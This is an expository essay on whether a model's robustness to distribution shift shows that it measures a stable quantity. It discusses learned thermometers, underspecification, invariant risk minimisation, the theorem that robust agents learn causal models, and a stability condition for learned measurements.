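# Robustness to distribution shift and the stability of what a learned model measures

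## What the question asks: accurate predictions, measured quantities and retrained models

A machine-learning model is robust to distribution shift when it keeps predicting well after the distribution of its data changes. Scientists and engineers often take this as a sign that the model tracks something real and stable, such as the temperature of a room, the severity of a disease or a law of motion. Learned thermometers are a simple case for examining that inference.

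Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, describes thermometers whose sensing and calibration come from learned models. Suppose a laboratory trains two of them on records that pair sensor signals with known temperatures, and both have the same small average error on held-out records. Placed side by side, they give nearly the same reading on a cold morning, but their readings diverge as the day warms, with the same device always reading higher. Random noise would produce differences in both directions that average out, whereas this difference depends on the temperature. Žliobaitė points out that in physical measurement, disagreement that depends on the measured quantity counts as a failure of measurement. Although both devices passed their tests, a user cannot tell which reading is correct, or whether either is.

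### Prediction, shift and measurement

Each thermometer is a predictor, a function *f* that takes an input *x* (the sensor signals) and returns a label *y* (a number of degrees). A training procedure picks *f* from a large family of candidates by making its average error on the training data small, and engineers then test it on new data from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats a passed test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from that source. The guarantee does not extend to data from other sources.

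Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of a model trained on patients at a few hospitals and then used at many. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, collect further cases. One system for grading diabetic eye disease matched certified ophthalmologists during training, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light. Sometimes the relationship between input and label also changes. A dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020, but by the end of 2022 the newer variants produced them less often.

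Robustness is always the robustness of one thing to changes in another. Freiesleben and Grote's definition has four parts: a target that should stay put, a modifier that changes, a domain that lists the changes that matter, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. Write *T* for the target and *T*ₘ for its value once someone has set the modifier to *m*. The target is robust if

*d*(*T*, *T*ₘ) ≤ *α* for every *m* in the domain,

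where *d* is a distance and *α* the tolerance. Since every model performs badly on some distribution, a claim of robustness that names no domain conveys very little.

Robustness here means predictive invariance, which requires a given model's predictions to stay about equally good across a stated set of shifts in the data. This requirement still allows the direction of the errors to change. A thermometer that reads one degree high all winter and one degree low all summer meets it, because the average size of its error is the same in both seasons. Yet a reading of 20 means the temperature is 19 degrees in January and 21 in July.

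Measurement is harder to define than prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports little consensus among philosophers on a definition, though most agree that measuring involves interacting with a concrete system to represent some aspect of it in abstract terms, such as numbers. Many also distinguish an instrument's indication, which is a state of the instrument such as the digits on its display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the system being measured, such as "The room is at 20 degrees, give or take half a degree." Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about how the instrument works.

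For a mercury thermometer, those assumptions come from physics and calibration. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes the classical picture, in which an instrument implements a fixed, physically grounded mapping from what it senses to the quantity of interest. A learned instrument often lacks this physical grounding. Its mapping depends on the training data, the choice of model and the error measure that training minimises, so two developers trying to measure the same thing may build different mappings.

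### One model in many settings, many models in one setting

Training only reduces error on the data at hand, and a flexible model can usually reach the same low error with many different parameter settings, much as one equation in two unknowns has many solutions. Incidental choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting values, then determine which solution training finds. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification.

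A realisation is any trained model that the procedure could have produced. It is admissible, meaning a legitimate alternative, if it follows the stated procedure and is meant to measure the same quantity. By analogy, a second air thermometer from the same laboratory is admissible, but a device that reports the temperature of the wall is not, however accurate it is, because it measures a different quantity. A context is one of the settings in which the quantity is supposed to keep its meaning, such as a site, a period, a group of patients or the state of a sensor. Moving an air thermometer from a dry room to a humid one changes the context but not the meaning of "air temperature".

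Semantic invariance is the condition that a model's output or internal variable stands for the same quantity across contexts and across realisations, which are the different models a laboratory might equally well have trained. Discussions of robustness often merge these two requirements. Invariance across contexts concerns a single model, such as whether one trained to measure air temperature still measures it in a humid room. For invariance across realisations, the context is fixed and the model varies, so the question is whether all the models the laboratory might have trained give the same temperature for the same air.

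What a model measures can stay the same across retraining but change across contexts, or the reverse. Imagine that a laboratory trains ten thermometers in a greenhouse where heat and humidity rise together, and that all ten learn to rely on humidity to the same degree. They will agree with one another everywhere, including in a hot, dry room where they all read too low. Only a change of context exposes this fault, because retraining reproduces it. In the opposite case, each thermometer's readings keep the same relation to temperature in every room, but that relation differs slightly between thermometers, so testing only one never reveals the difference.

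Real failures divide in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues describe an image classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink was predictive in the training data, so any predictor that minimised error there would have used it, and retraining would have reproduced the defect. They call this a structural failure. In their own experiments in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, they found a different kind of failure. Predictors that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, scored alike on ordinary held-out data, but their scores diverged on stress tests, which use specially designed or shifted inputs.

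Machine learning practice covers variation in data much better than variation in models. Freiesleben and Grote observe that engineers test an individual model on varied data, whereas scientists who carry out what philosophers call robustness analysis compare varied models and look for what they share. For instance, many climate models include warming by greenhouse gases, and philosophers have taken this common core as support for the claim that the gases cause warming. When machine learning engineers have several good models, they usually merge them into an ensemble to gain accuracy, which hides the disagreement between models that a metrologist would want to inspect.

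### Where the quantity may lie

"The quantity the model measures" can refer to the model's output. With the thermometers, this is the number on the display, so anyone can compare two devices without opening either. Žliobaitė's argument and the question of how closely accurate thermometers have to agree both concern outputs.

The quantity may instead be a variable inside the model. A neural network responds to an input with a pattern of activity across its units, called its representation of that input. A feature is a direction or unit in the representation that researchers interpret as standing for something. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a feature both to predict the presence or expression of a concept and to causally influence it, so that turning the feature up or down changes the related behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims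 to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any subspace of the representation and treats its meaning as a separate empirical question. Under the stricter definition, a researcher who reports a feature for refusal in a language model is also claiming that it plays a causal part in refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that the direction may still be only one of several structures through which the model represents refusal.

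Two networks can produce the same outputs from different internal variables. For example, both may return the same temperature for every input, while one represents temperature along a single direction and the other computes it at the last step from quantities with no everyday name. Žliobaitė's condition for a stable measurement therefore requires the readings to agree but allows the representations to differ. Theorems about identifiability, the property that a model's observable behaviour fixes its internal variables, concern the representations. So do experiments that compare separately trained networks and most claims in interpretability, the study of what models learn and why they behave as they do.

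Finally, the quantity may be a variable or law that an observer infers from the model's behavior, without reading it from the display or the network's activity. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes good decisions under a large set of shifts. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, an observer who knows the best decision under every shift in the set can reconstruct which variables in the environment influence which, and how strongly. The observer does this by finding the points at which the best decision changes, without examining the agent's internals. Applying the result to a particular feature inside a network requires a further argument.

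A law inferred in this way can also be wrong. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model of orbital mechanics that predicted the paths of planets accurately. The researchers applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits, to the model's predictions of force to recover the law behind them. The resulting formula made no physical sense, so the model had predicted the paths accurately without learning Newton's law.

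### When two readings count as the same

In all of these comparisons, readings are equivalent if they differ only by a stated set of harmless changes, so the numbers need not be identical. A Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer in the same warm bath show different numbers but measure the same temperature, because the rule °F = °C × 9/5 + 32 converts every reading of one into the correct reading of the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, the choice between the two scales rests on human consensus, not on facts about nature.

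The kind of scale determines which changes to its values lose no information. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales, so one can multiply their values by a positive number and add a constant. This keeps equal differences equal but can change ratios, which is why water at 60 °C is not twice as hot as water at 30 °C. The Kelvin scale starts at a true zero and allows only multiplication by a positive number. A scale that records only order, like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, allows any change that keeps the order.

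The gap between Celsius and Fahrenheit readings also grows with temperature, from 32 at the freezing point of water to 112 at its boiling point, so a growing gap doesn't prove that two instruments measure different things. The disagreement between the learned thermometers is a problem because both are supposed to report degrees Celsius, so a difference in units can't explain it. Recalibration would fix it if one fixed formula converted one thermometer's readings into the other's in every context, but no change of units will help if the formula that works in dry air fails in humid air. The permitted conversions must also be chosen before the comparison, because almost any two instruments can be made to agree if enough conversions are allowed.

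Comparing variables inside networks requires ignoring more differences, because no label fixes their units or order. One network may hold temperature in its third unit and another may hold minus twice the temperature in its ninth, but both represent temperature. Some mathematical results therefore guarantee sameness up to reordering and rescaling. A weaker guarantee is sameness up to an invertible linear map, which also allows mixing. A network that stores temperature plus humidity and temperature minus humidity has lost no information, but neither variable is temperature. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. Evidence can identify the correct class without identifying the correct hypothesis within it, so a claim of sameness is less informative when the class is larger.

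### Three views

On one view, a model that is robust across a wide enough range of shifts must have found the real variable or causal structure behind its data, because nothing else would keep its predictions accurate.

Another view is that accurate predictions, even under distribution shift, don't establish which quantity a model measures. Proponents of this view want a separate test of whether all admissible realisations give equivalent readings across the relevant contexts.

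A third view holds that different instruments, including retrained models, measure the same quantity if they give equivalent readings throughout the range in which people use them. Once they agree in this way, no further question remains about a real variable behind the readings.

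## The view that robustness shows a model has found the real variable

The argument for this view is that shortcuts fail when conditions change. The greenhouse thermometers that relied on humidity would give wrong readings as soon as someone dried the air, and other changes would expose other shortcuts. A statistical method and a 2024 theorem support this idea.

### Relations that hold in every environment

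Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from data gathered in several environments. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as ordinary cells, or cells in which experimenters have disabled a gene. Suppose a target variable has a few direct causes among the variables that someone has measured. Disturbing those causes, or anything else except the target itself, changes how often their various values occur, but it doesn't change how the target responds to them. In the linear case, this means that some fixed set of weights *γ* satisfies

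*Y*ᵉ = *μ* + *X*ᵉ*γ* + *ε*ᵉ

in every environment *e*. Here *Y* is the target, *X* the list of measured variables, *μ* a constant and *ε* random noise. The weights are zero outside some subset of the variables, and the noise is independent of that subset and has the same distribution everywhere.

Peters and colleagues reason in the opposite direction, from stable prediction to the true variables. They test whether each possible subset of the variables predicts the target with the same weights and the same spread of errors in all environments. Often several subsets pass, so the method returns only the variables that all of them share. If sunlight alone and sunlight with humidity both pass as predictors of a greenhouse's temperature, it returns sunlight, but if sunlight alone and humidity alone both pass, it returns nothing. Because the method returns only shared variables, there is at least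 a 95% chance that every variable it returns belongs to the true subset, provided each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

One of their examples comes from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the altered cells than in the unaltered ones, so a model with no predictors failed the test. After accounting for a second gene, YPL273W, they could no longer detect a difference between the two groups. That makes YPL273W a candidate cause, though the method would return no causes if a set of predictors without it also passed.

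The guarantee holds only if no experiment acts directly on the target and, in the main version, no hidden variable influences it. With a single environment, the empty set of predictors always passes, so the method identifies no causes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set that the data identify, and stronger disturbances rule out more alternatives. Peters and colleagues state their central assumption without the word "causality" and prove separately that direct causes satisfy it. Other sets of variables can satisfy it too, so a relation that holds in every available environment may still not be causal.

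### Building invariance into training

This method needs a list of meaningful variables to test. An image classifier receives thousands of pixels, so it has to learn the variables as well as the relation. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is a training objective for this purpose. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. In the definition that *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives, the combined predictor is invariant if one and the same *w* is the best possible classifier for those features in every training environment. IRM looks for the most accurate predictor that meets this condition:

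minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ), where *w* must minimise *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) in each environment *e* separately,

and *R*ᵉ is the average error in environment *e*.

A standard test case uses coloured pictures of handwritten digits. Suppose colour agrees with the correct label in 90% of the pictures in one environment and in 80% of those in another. The best classifier for the first environment gives colour more weight than the best classifier for the second, so no single classifier is best in both, and the constraint excludes colour. The digit's shape has the same relation to the label in both environments, so the constraint allows it.

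Solving this problem exactly is hard, because each candidate representation requires a further search for the best classifier in every environment. Engineers therefore replace the constraint with a penalty. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) writes the practical objective for a whole predictor *h* as a sum over environments of

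*R*ᵉ(*h*) + *λ* · (slope of *R*ᵉ(*t* · *h*) at *t* = 1)²,

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The slope is zero when scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. This is a much weaker demand than the original one, since a predictor can have the right overall scale in every environment and still use the wrong features. The method also presupposes that an invariant representation exists.

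### A theorem about robust agents

Both methods use invariance to find causes. Neither settles whether a model could be robust in some other way, through a regularity it happened to learn in training. Richens and Everitt rule this out for a broad class of problems, whatever the model's architecture or training.

They describe a problem with a causal influence diagram. The environment is a set of chance variables, with arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. Two more nodes stand for the agent's decision and its utility, a number that measures how well things turned out. Arrows into the decision show what the agent observes. An ordinary classifier fits this scheme, with the label it outputs as the decision and the negative of its error as the utility.

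A shift is a change to the chance variables. Richens and Everitt use local interventions, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. They also allow mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*. Specifying these changes doesn't require knowing the direction of the arrows in the causal graph, so the proof doesn't assume the directions it is meant to recover.

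The agent receives a description of the shift and answers with a policy, a rule that turns its observations into a decision. It gets no chance to retrain. Its regret is the utility it loses by not using the best policy, and a robust agent keeps this loss small under every shift *σ*:

*V*ₘₐₓ(*σ*) − *V*(*σ*) ≤ *δ*,

where *V*(*σ*) is the average utility that the agent's policy achieves, *V*ₘₐₓ(*σ*) the highest that any policy could achieve, and *δ* the regret bound.

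The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect any chance variable that in turn affects the utility, which is true of most prediction tasks. It also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment's distribution, because if one decision were best everywhere, an agent could be robust without learning anything about the environment. Finally, the chance variables must include all common causes, and the observer must know the utility function.

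In the exact version of the theorem, *δ* is zero. For almost all such problems, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions then determine every arrow and every probability among the variables upstream of the utility. "Almost all" means that probabilities drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero chance of producing an exception. An exception arises when one variable changes only the spread of a second and the utility depends only on the second variable's average, because then no decision depends on the first.

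The approximate version allows a small positive *δ*. The observer then recovers each probability with an error that grows in proportion to *δ*, and may miss arrows for weak influences. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can achieve low regret. Being robust to all these shifts is therefore equivalent, up to these errors, to having the information in a causal model.

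They illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to assess patients well from the first day, without trying out random decisions first. If the doctor can do this for any such treatment, the theorem implies that the doctor has good approximate knowledge of how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms, including relations between conditions that the doctor never observes directly.

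Most agents change their surroundings, which the original assumptions exclude. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the conclusion still holds when the agent's actions affect variables that matter to its utility. An example is a sprinkler controller that is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for the water it uses. The extension has limitations, which appear in their workshop paper from the same year, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. That paper requires the observer to know in advance which variables surround the decision in the diagram, and how the decision changes the ones it directly affects. Its algorithm covers only agents with zero regret, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

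### Reading a probability from a switching point

The recovery works by finding mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan work through a case with two yes-or-no variables, which we can picture as a switch and a valve. The agent guesses whether the valve is open or shut and scores one point if it is right. The valve is open 70% of the time when the switch is off and 10% of the time when it is on. The observer doesn't know these figures and can only announce shifts and watch the guesses.

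If the observer announces that the switch is off, a perfect agent guesses "open". If the observer announces that someone has forced the valve shut, it guesses "shut". Now the observer announces a mixture: with probability *q* the switch is off and the valve behaves as usual, and otherwise someone forces the valve shut. Write *p* for the unknown probability that the valve is open when the switch is off. Guessing "open" earns *qp* points on average, and guessing "shut" earns the rest, 1 − *qp*. The two guesses are equally good when *qp* = 1/2, so the agent changes its guess at

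*q* = 1/(2*p*).

The observer tries many values of *q* and finds the change at 5/7, which gives *p* = 7/10. The observer then repeats the procedure with the switch on, this time mixing in a valve that someone forces open, and finds the change at 5/9, so the valve is shut 90% of the time. Since turning the switch on lowers the chance of an open valve from 70% to 10%, there must be an arrow from the switch to the valve.

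The agent never reports a probability, and it may not store one in any recognisable form. But an agent that behaved as though *p* were 0.6 would change its guess at 5/6 instead of 5/7 and guess wrongly on every mixture in between. If the agent's losses are small, so is the error in the inferred *p*. With a regret bound of 0.05 points under each shift, the agent can change its guess anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.75, and the observer infers a *p* between 0.67 and 0.74. With a bound of 0.01, the inferred *p* is between 0.69 and 0.71.

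### What the recovered model leaves open

In the example, the observer began with the concepts of a switch and a valve. The theorem also starts with variables the observer supplies, and the agent's behaviour then reveals how they are related. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the result as answering what causal relations an agent believes in, given that the questioner represents the world in certain terms. Another observer could start with different variables and, if they met the assumptions, recover a different diagram from the same agent. So the procedure can't determine whether the agent itself uses a particular variable, such as temperature.

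Much of the difficulty is in learning suitable variables from raw data. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) reports that learning robust causal representations from correlated, low-level sensors is "practically intractable" when researchers can make only a few interventions. The same conditions often apply to learned thermometers, which have many correlated signals and few cases where someone varied one condition while holding the others fixed.

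The Alignment Forum post also objects that the agent is told the shift. Real agents have to notice changes through their senses, whereas in the theorem a description of the change arrives from outside the diagram. Richens and Everitt answer this well by pointing out that knowing the shift only makes the task easier. An agent that copes without the description could also receive it and ignore it, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. Robustness therefore still implies causal knowledge when the agent isn't told the shift, but it is harder to achieve, because an agent can't adapt to a change it can't detect. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops agents that track a joint probability over the state of the world and the shift in force. The framework includes a causal model from the start, so these agents' robustness is built on causal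 knowledge and doesn't test whether robustness produces it.

The most important objection for interpretability is that the observer recovers the causal model from decisions alone. The post compares this with a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. If a person's choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms, an observer can work out a utility function that those choices maximise, but the person may not consult such a function when choosing. Similarly, a causal model that an observer can extract from a policy may not exist as a separate part of the agent.

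Richens and Everitt claim only that the policy is informationally equivalent to a causal model, which is compatible with the objection. They also cite a different kind of evidence, from a language model that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a linear representation of the board inside the model. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in its training data. This supports the idea that networks can hold usable models of their surroundings, but the researchers obtained the evidence by intervening on the network's internals, which the theorem doesn't involve. Behaviour can also be a poor guide to structure. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, models with and without the correct causal graph built in had matching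 errors on shifted data when they could observe every variable. The graph made a difference when some variables were hidden or the layout of the environment changed.

Even a correct causal model doesn't guarantee a stable reading. Peters and colleagues look for predictors that cause the target, but a thermometer works from an effect of temperature. If a sensor has random error, and room temperatures vary around 15 °C in January and 25 °C in July with the same spread as that error, the best estimate lies halfway between the signal and the seasonal average. For a signal of 20 °C, it is 17.5 °C in January and 22.5 °C in July. A predictor that uses the season to minimise its error will therefore give two different readings for one signal, although the sensor hasn't changed. Label shift is a change in how common the target's values are, and *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*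 (2024) proves that models built on invariant representations are prone to error under it.

### How wide the tested shifts must be

The theorem assumes robustness to an enormous set of shifts, while a benchmark usually contains a handful. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions: leave it alone, swap its values, fix it at yes, or fix it at no. Ten such variables give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations, and the observer also needs mixtures of these.

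Suppose a benchmark tests the valve agent only at *q* = 0, 1/2 and 1. An agent that behaves as though *p* were 0.6 gets all three right, as does an agent that uses any other value between 0.5 and 1. Eleven evenly spaced tests would narrow the range to between about 0.63 and 0.71. Averaging can also hide the error. The agent that uses 0.6 loses only about 0.01 points on average over all values of *q*, but nearly 0.17 at the worst value. The theorem requires low regret under each shift separately, and a high average score doesn't establish that.

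IRM has a similar problem when there are too few environments, because shortcuts can cancel out. For example, two blood markers might both rise with a disease for reasons peculiar to each hospital. In hospital A the first marker rises by 3 units and the second by 1, and in hospital B the first rises by 1 and the second by 3. Neither marker has a stable relation to the disease, but their sum rises by 4 in both hospitals and, if the random variation is also the same, appears invariant. At a third hospital where each marker rises by 1, the sum rises by only 2, so it is no longer invariant. More shortcuts can cancel out in more ways, so the number of environments needed grows with the number of shortcuts.

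Flexible models can fail even more sharply. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) constructs a predictor that uses the invariant features on all but a small fraction of the training data and the shortcuts everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, so the objective does little to rule it out. In a new environment whose average lies far enough from those of the training environments, most inputs fall in the region where the predictor uses the shortcuts, so it makes the same mistakes as an ordinarily trained model.

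Other failures come from the objective or its optimisation. Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), ran IRM on a synthetic classification task and, with one optimisation method, got a loss of 0.69 on both the training and the test data. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the loss of a predictor that ignores the input and gives each of two classes a probability of one half. Such a predictor is perfectly invariant but has not identified any predictive variable. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) describes a problem that arises even when the right features are available. The share of smokers can differ between hospitals while smoking keeps the same relation to disease, and this difference alone makes existing invariant-learning methods perform worse. Kim (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, notes that a method may learn only some of the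 invariant features, and these may be missing from later data.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, examine how much shift the training data need. They used a version of the coloured digits in which a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that classified perfectly by shape would score 75%. Each environment is numbered by the share of pictures in which colour disagrees with the label. They trained models on a narrow pair of environments (0.1 and 0.2) and on a wide pair (0.1 and 0.5), then tested all of them at 0.9, where colour usually points to the wrong label.

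| Training method | Narrow pair: accuracy at 0.1 | Narrow pair: accuracy at 0.9 | Wide pair: accuracy at 0.1 | Wide pair: accuracy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.6% | 28.3% | 76.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 85.2% | 15.2% | 63.8% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 64.6% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% |

With the narrow pair, IRM did worse in the unfamiliar environment than ordinary training, which makes no attempt at invariance. A second version of IRM fell less, to 42.8%, but scored only 58.2% at 0.1. With the wide pair, the main version came much closer to the models that never saw colour. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours in the test pictures, IRM's accuracy changed by more than 60 percentage points after training on the narrow pair and by no more than about 10 after the wide pair. In a further series with ordinary training, they widened the gap between the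 two training environments from 0.10 to 0.55. Accuracy at 0.9 rose from 28% to 56%, while accuracy at 0.1 fell from 84% to 73%.

These experiments support the view better than the accompanying theorems do. Zheng and Teng prove an error bound that improves as *α* grows, and they interpret *α* as the amount of shift. But *α* is an upper limit on how far apart the environments are, so even identical environments satisfy it.

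Their regression example also suggests that the kind of shift matters as well as its size, because a shift exposes a shortcut only if it disturbs that shortcut. In the example, a model predicts an outcome from one of its causes and one of its effects. Ordinary training gives the effect a weight of *b*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the variance of the noise in the outcome and *c* is the variance of the noise in the effect. When *c* is large, the effect predicts the outcome poorly and the model relies more on the cause. The variance of the cause itself doesn't appear in the formula, so environments could differ enormously in that variance and the model would still rely on the effect as much as before.

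Engineers may also have good reason to keep a shortcut. In *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) represent shifts in a causal graph and obtain stable predictors by disabling the arrows that may change. They find a trade-off between stability and average performance, so the right amount of stability depends on how much one worries about large shifts. In the digits example, the models that never saw colour score about 20 points less at 0.1 than the ones that used it. A developer who expects only mild shifts would choose the model that uses colour, and that model would pass every test with mild shifts.

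Defenders can answer that none of these failures is a counterexample, because the theorem concerns robust agents and the failed IRM models were not robust. Richens and Everitt predict such failures, because they show that adapting to shifts involves a hidden causal discovery problem. If labels cause features, but the training data also fit features causing labels, no learning method can guarantee low regret under shifts to both. This defends the theorem, but a developer who has run only a few tests still doesn't know whether the model is robust in the sense the theorem requires. The models that Zheng and Teng trained on the narrow pair scored about 80% in both training environments, and only the test at 0.9 revealed their failure.

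A more promising reply is that weaker robustness might still require some causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts have learned part of the causal model, although they don't prove it. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and Bellot, 2025) considers goals instead of shifts. It proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model must become more accurate as the agent performs better or its goals grow more complex. Peters and colleagues already have a partial result for measured variables, since the set of causes they can identify grows with the number of environments. In all these cases, how much an observer can conclude depends on which disturbances the agent has withstood. For example, if a thermometer has stayed accurate in dry and humid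 rooms, we can conclude that it doesn't depend on humidity, but we can't yet rule out that it depends on air pressure.

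## The view that good prediction leaves the measured quantity open

Two models can be equally accurate across many conditions and still disagree with each other. Their accuracy limits how much they can disagree, but some disagreement is possible as long as both make errors. Anyone who wants to call a model's output a measurement therefore has to examine that disagreement directly, as Žliobaitė has argued for retrained models. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and other mental traits, found a related problem much earlier when they compared groups of people.

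### Instruments that come from training

A model becomes what Žliobaitė calls a learned measurement function when people treat its output as a measurement of some quantity *z*. She writes it as a mapping

*m*: *X* × *C* → ℝ,

where *X* is the set of possible inputs, *C* the set of contexts in which *z* keeps its meaning, and ℝ the real numbers. An ordinary predictor has almost the same form. The difference lies in what people do with the output. They compare it with other readings, act on it or use it in further analysis, often where nobody has a correct value to check it against.

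Žliobaitė argues that the meaning of a learned model's output emerges from the learning process. That is too strong when the labels come from a trusted thermometer, because the labels then fix what the output should be, though only for conditions like those in the training records. Under other conditions, the output depends on how the model extends the pattern, and two models can extend it differently.

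Her condition for a stable measurement compares all the admissible realisations of a learning process. Let *M* be the set of measurement functions they produce. The measurement of *z* is stable if

*m*₁(*φ*₁(*o*), *c*) ≈ *m*₂(*φ*₂(*o*), *c*)

for all *m*₁ and *m*₂ in *M*, every observation *o* and every context *c* in *C*. An observation is the raw material available on one occasion, such as the signals of all the sensors in a room at noon. The function *φ*₁ selects or transforms the parts that the first model uses, and *φ*₂ does the same for the second, so the two models may work from different sensors. The sign ≈ means that the readings match after any conversion the scale permits, such as a change of units.

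Žliobaitė writes robustness as *m*(*x*) ≈ *m*(*x* + *δ*) for every permitted disturbance *δ*. This compares one model's outputs on different inputs, whereas the stability condition compares different models' outputs on the same observation. Robustness can therefore be tested on one model with many inputs, but a stability test needs several models, however thoroughly any one of them has been tested.

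The stability condition also has the same context *c* on both sides, so it never compares readings from different contexts. The ten greenhouse thermometers satisfy it even though they all rely on humidity. Žliobaitė accepts that models can agree and still be inaccurate, and she treats stability as an addition to the usual tests of accuracy, calibration and robustness. Her formula covers agreement between realisations, so we need separate evidence that a reading keeps its meaning from one context to the next.

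The condition also does not specify how much two models may disagree. Models trained on different finite samples almost never agree exactly, so a laboratory has to choose a tolerance. Žliobaitė leaves statistical guarantees of stability as an open problem.

Žliobaitė thinks that training for invariance would not, in general, remove the disagreement. Several predictors can satisfy the constraint of invariant risk minimisation, particularly when there are few environments or the available signals are correlated. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the error in the worst of a set of distributions, so any two models with the same worst-case error are equally good solutions. She adds that causal knowledge may narrow down which variables a model should use without settling how it should turn them into a number.

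The theorem of Richens and Everitt partly answers her. If two agents are perfectly robust to every mixture of local interventions, an observer recovers the same probabilities from both. But the recovered probabilities can differ if the agents are even slightly imperfect. In the example of the switch and the valve, two agents could both meet a regret bound of 0.05 points, yet the probabilities an observer infers from them could differ by 0.07.

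### Temperature from gas sensors

Žliobaitė tests her argument on a public dataset of air-quality records, which combine the signals of several chemical sensors with humidity and temperature. The task is to infer the temperature from the other columns. She fits two linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Both receive absolute humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air, and relative humidity. Each also receives two gas sensors that the other doesn't have:

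| | Shared inputs | Gas sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | absolute and relative humidity | carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides |
| Model B | absolute and relative humidity | non-methane hydrocarbons, nitrogen dioxide |

Her code removes every record with a missing value and keeps the rest in chronological order. It trains on the first 60% of the series, skips the next 20%, and tests on the last 20%. Leaving this gap makes the shift more pronounced. Chemical sensors change their behaviour over time, but the meaning of "temperature" stays the same.

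The two models pass the usual checks about equally well. Their mean squared errors are comparable in the training period and again in the test period. To check calibration, Žliobaitė puts an interval around each prediction, with a width based on the training errors, and counts how often the true temperature falls inside it. An 80% interval should contain the true temperature 80% of the time. Both models come reasonably close across the nine levels she tests, from 10% to 90%. To check robustness, she adds increasing amounts of random noise to the test inputs, and both models' errors rise along similar curves.

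Then she subtracts one model's prediction from the other's for each test record and plots the difference against the true temperature. The size and direction of the difference both vary with temperature, so random noise can't explain it. If a user replaced one model with the other, the readings would change by an amount that depends on the temperature, even though no standard test had given a reason to prefer either model.

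In Žliobaitė's framework, the disagreement means that the procedure has failed to define a measurement, and she doesn't conclude that either model is wrong. Until the procedure defines a measurement, people should treat the outputs of both models as useful stand-ins for temperature. Checking them against the true temperatures in the dataset would be little help in choosing between the models, because the two are about equally close on average, and in actual use the true temperature would be missing.

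### Whether the two models come from one procedure

One counterexample refutes the claim that accuracy, calibration and robustness guarantee that models agree. It can't show how often accurate models disagree or by how much, and this one comes from one dataset, one split and two linear models. The noise test is also mild by the standards of robustness research, because it disturbs each input independently. Someone who thinks robust models find the real variable could reply that neither model has been tested on enough kinds of shift to count as robust.

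Ordinary linear regression has no random element, so repeating the training with the same records and sensors gives the same weights. All of the disagreement comes from the choice of sensors, which raises the question of whether two models with different sensors are realisations of the same procedure.

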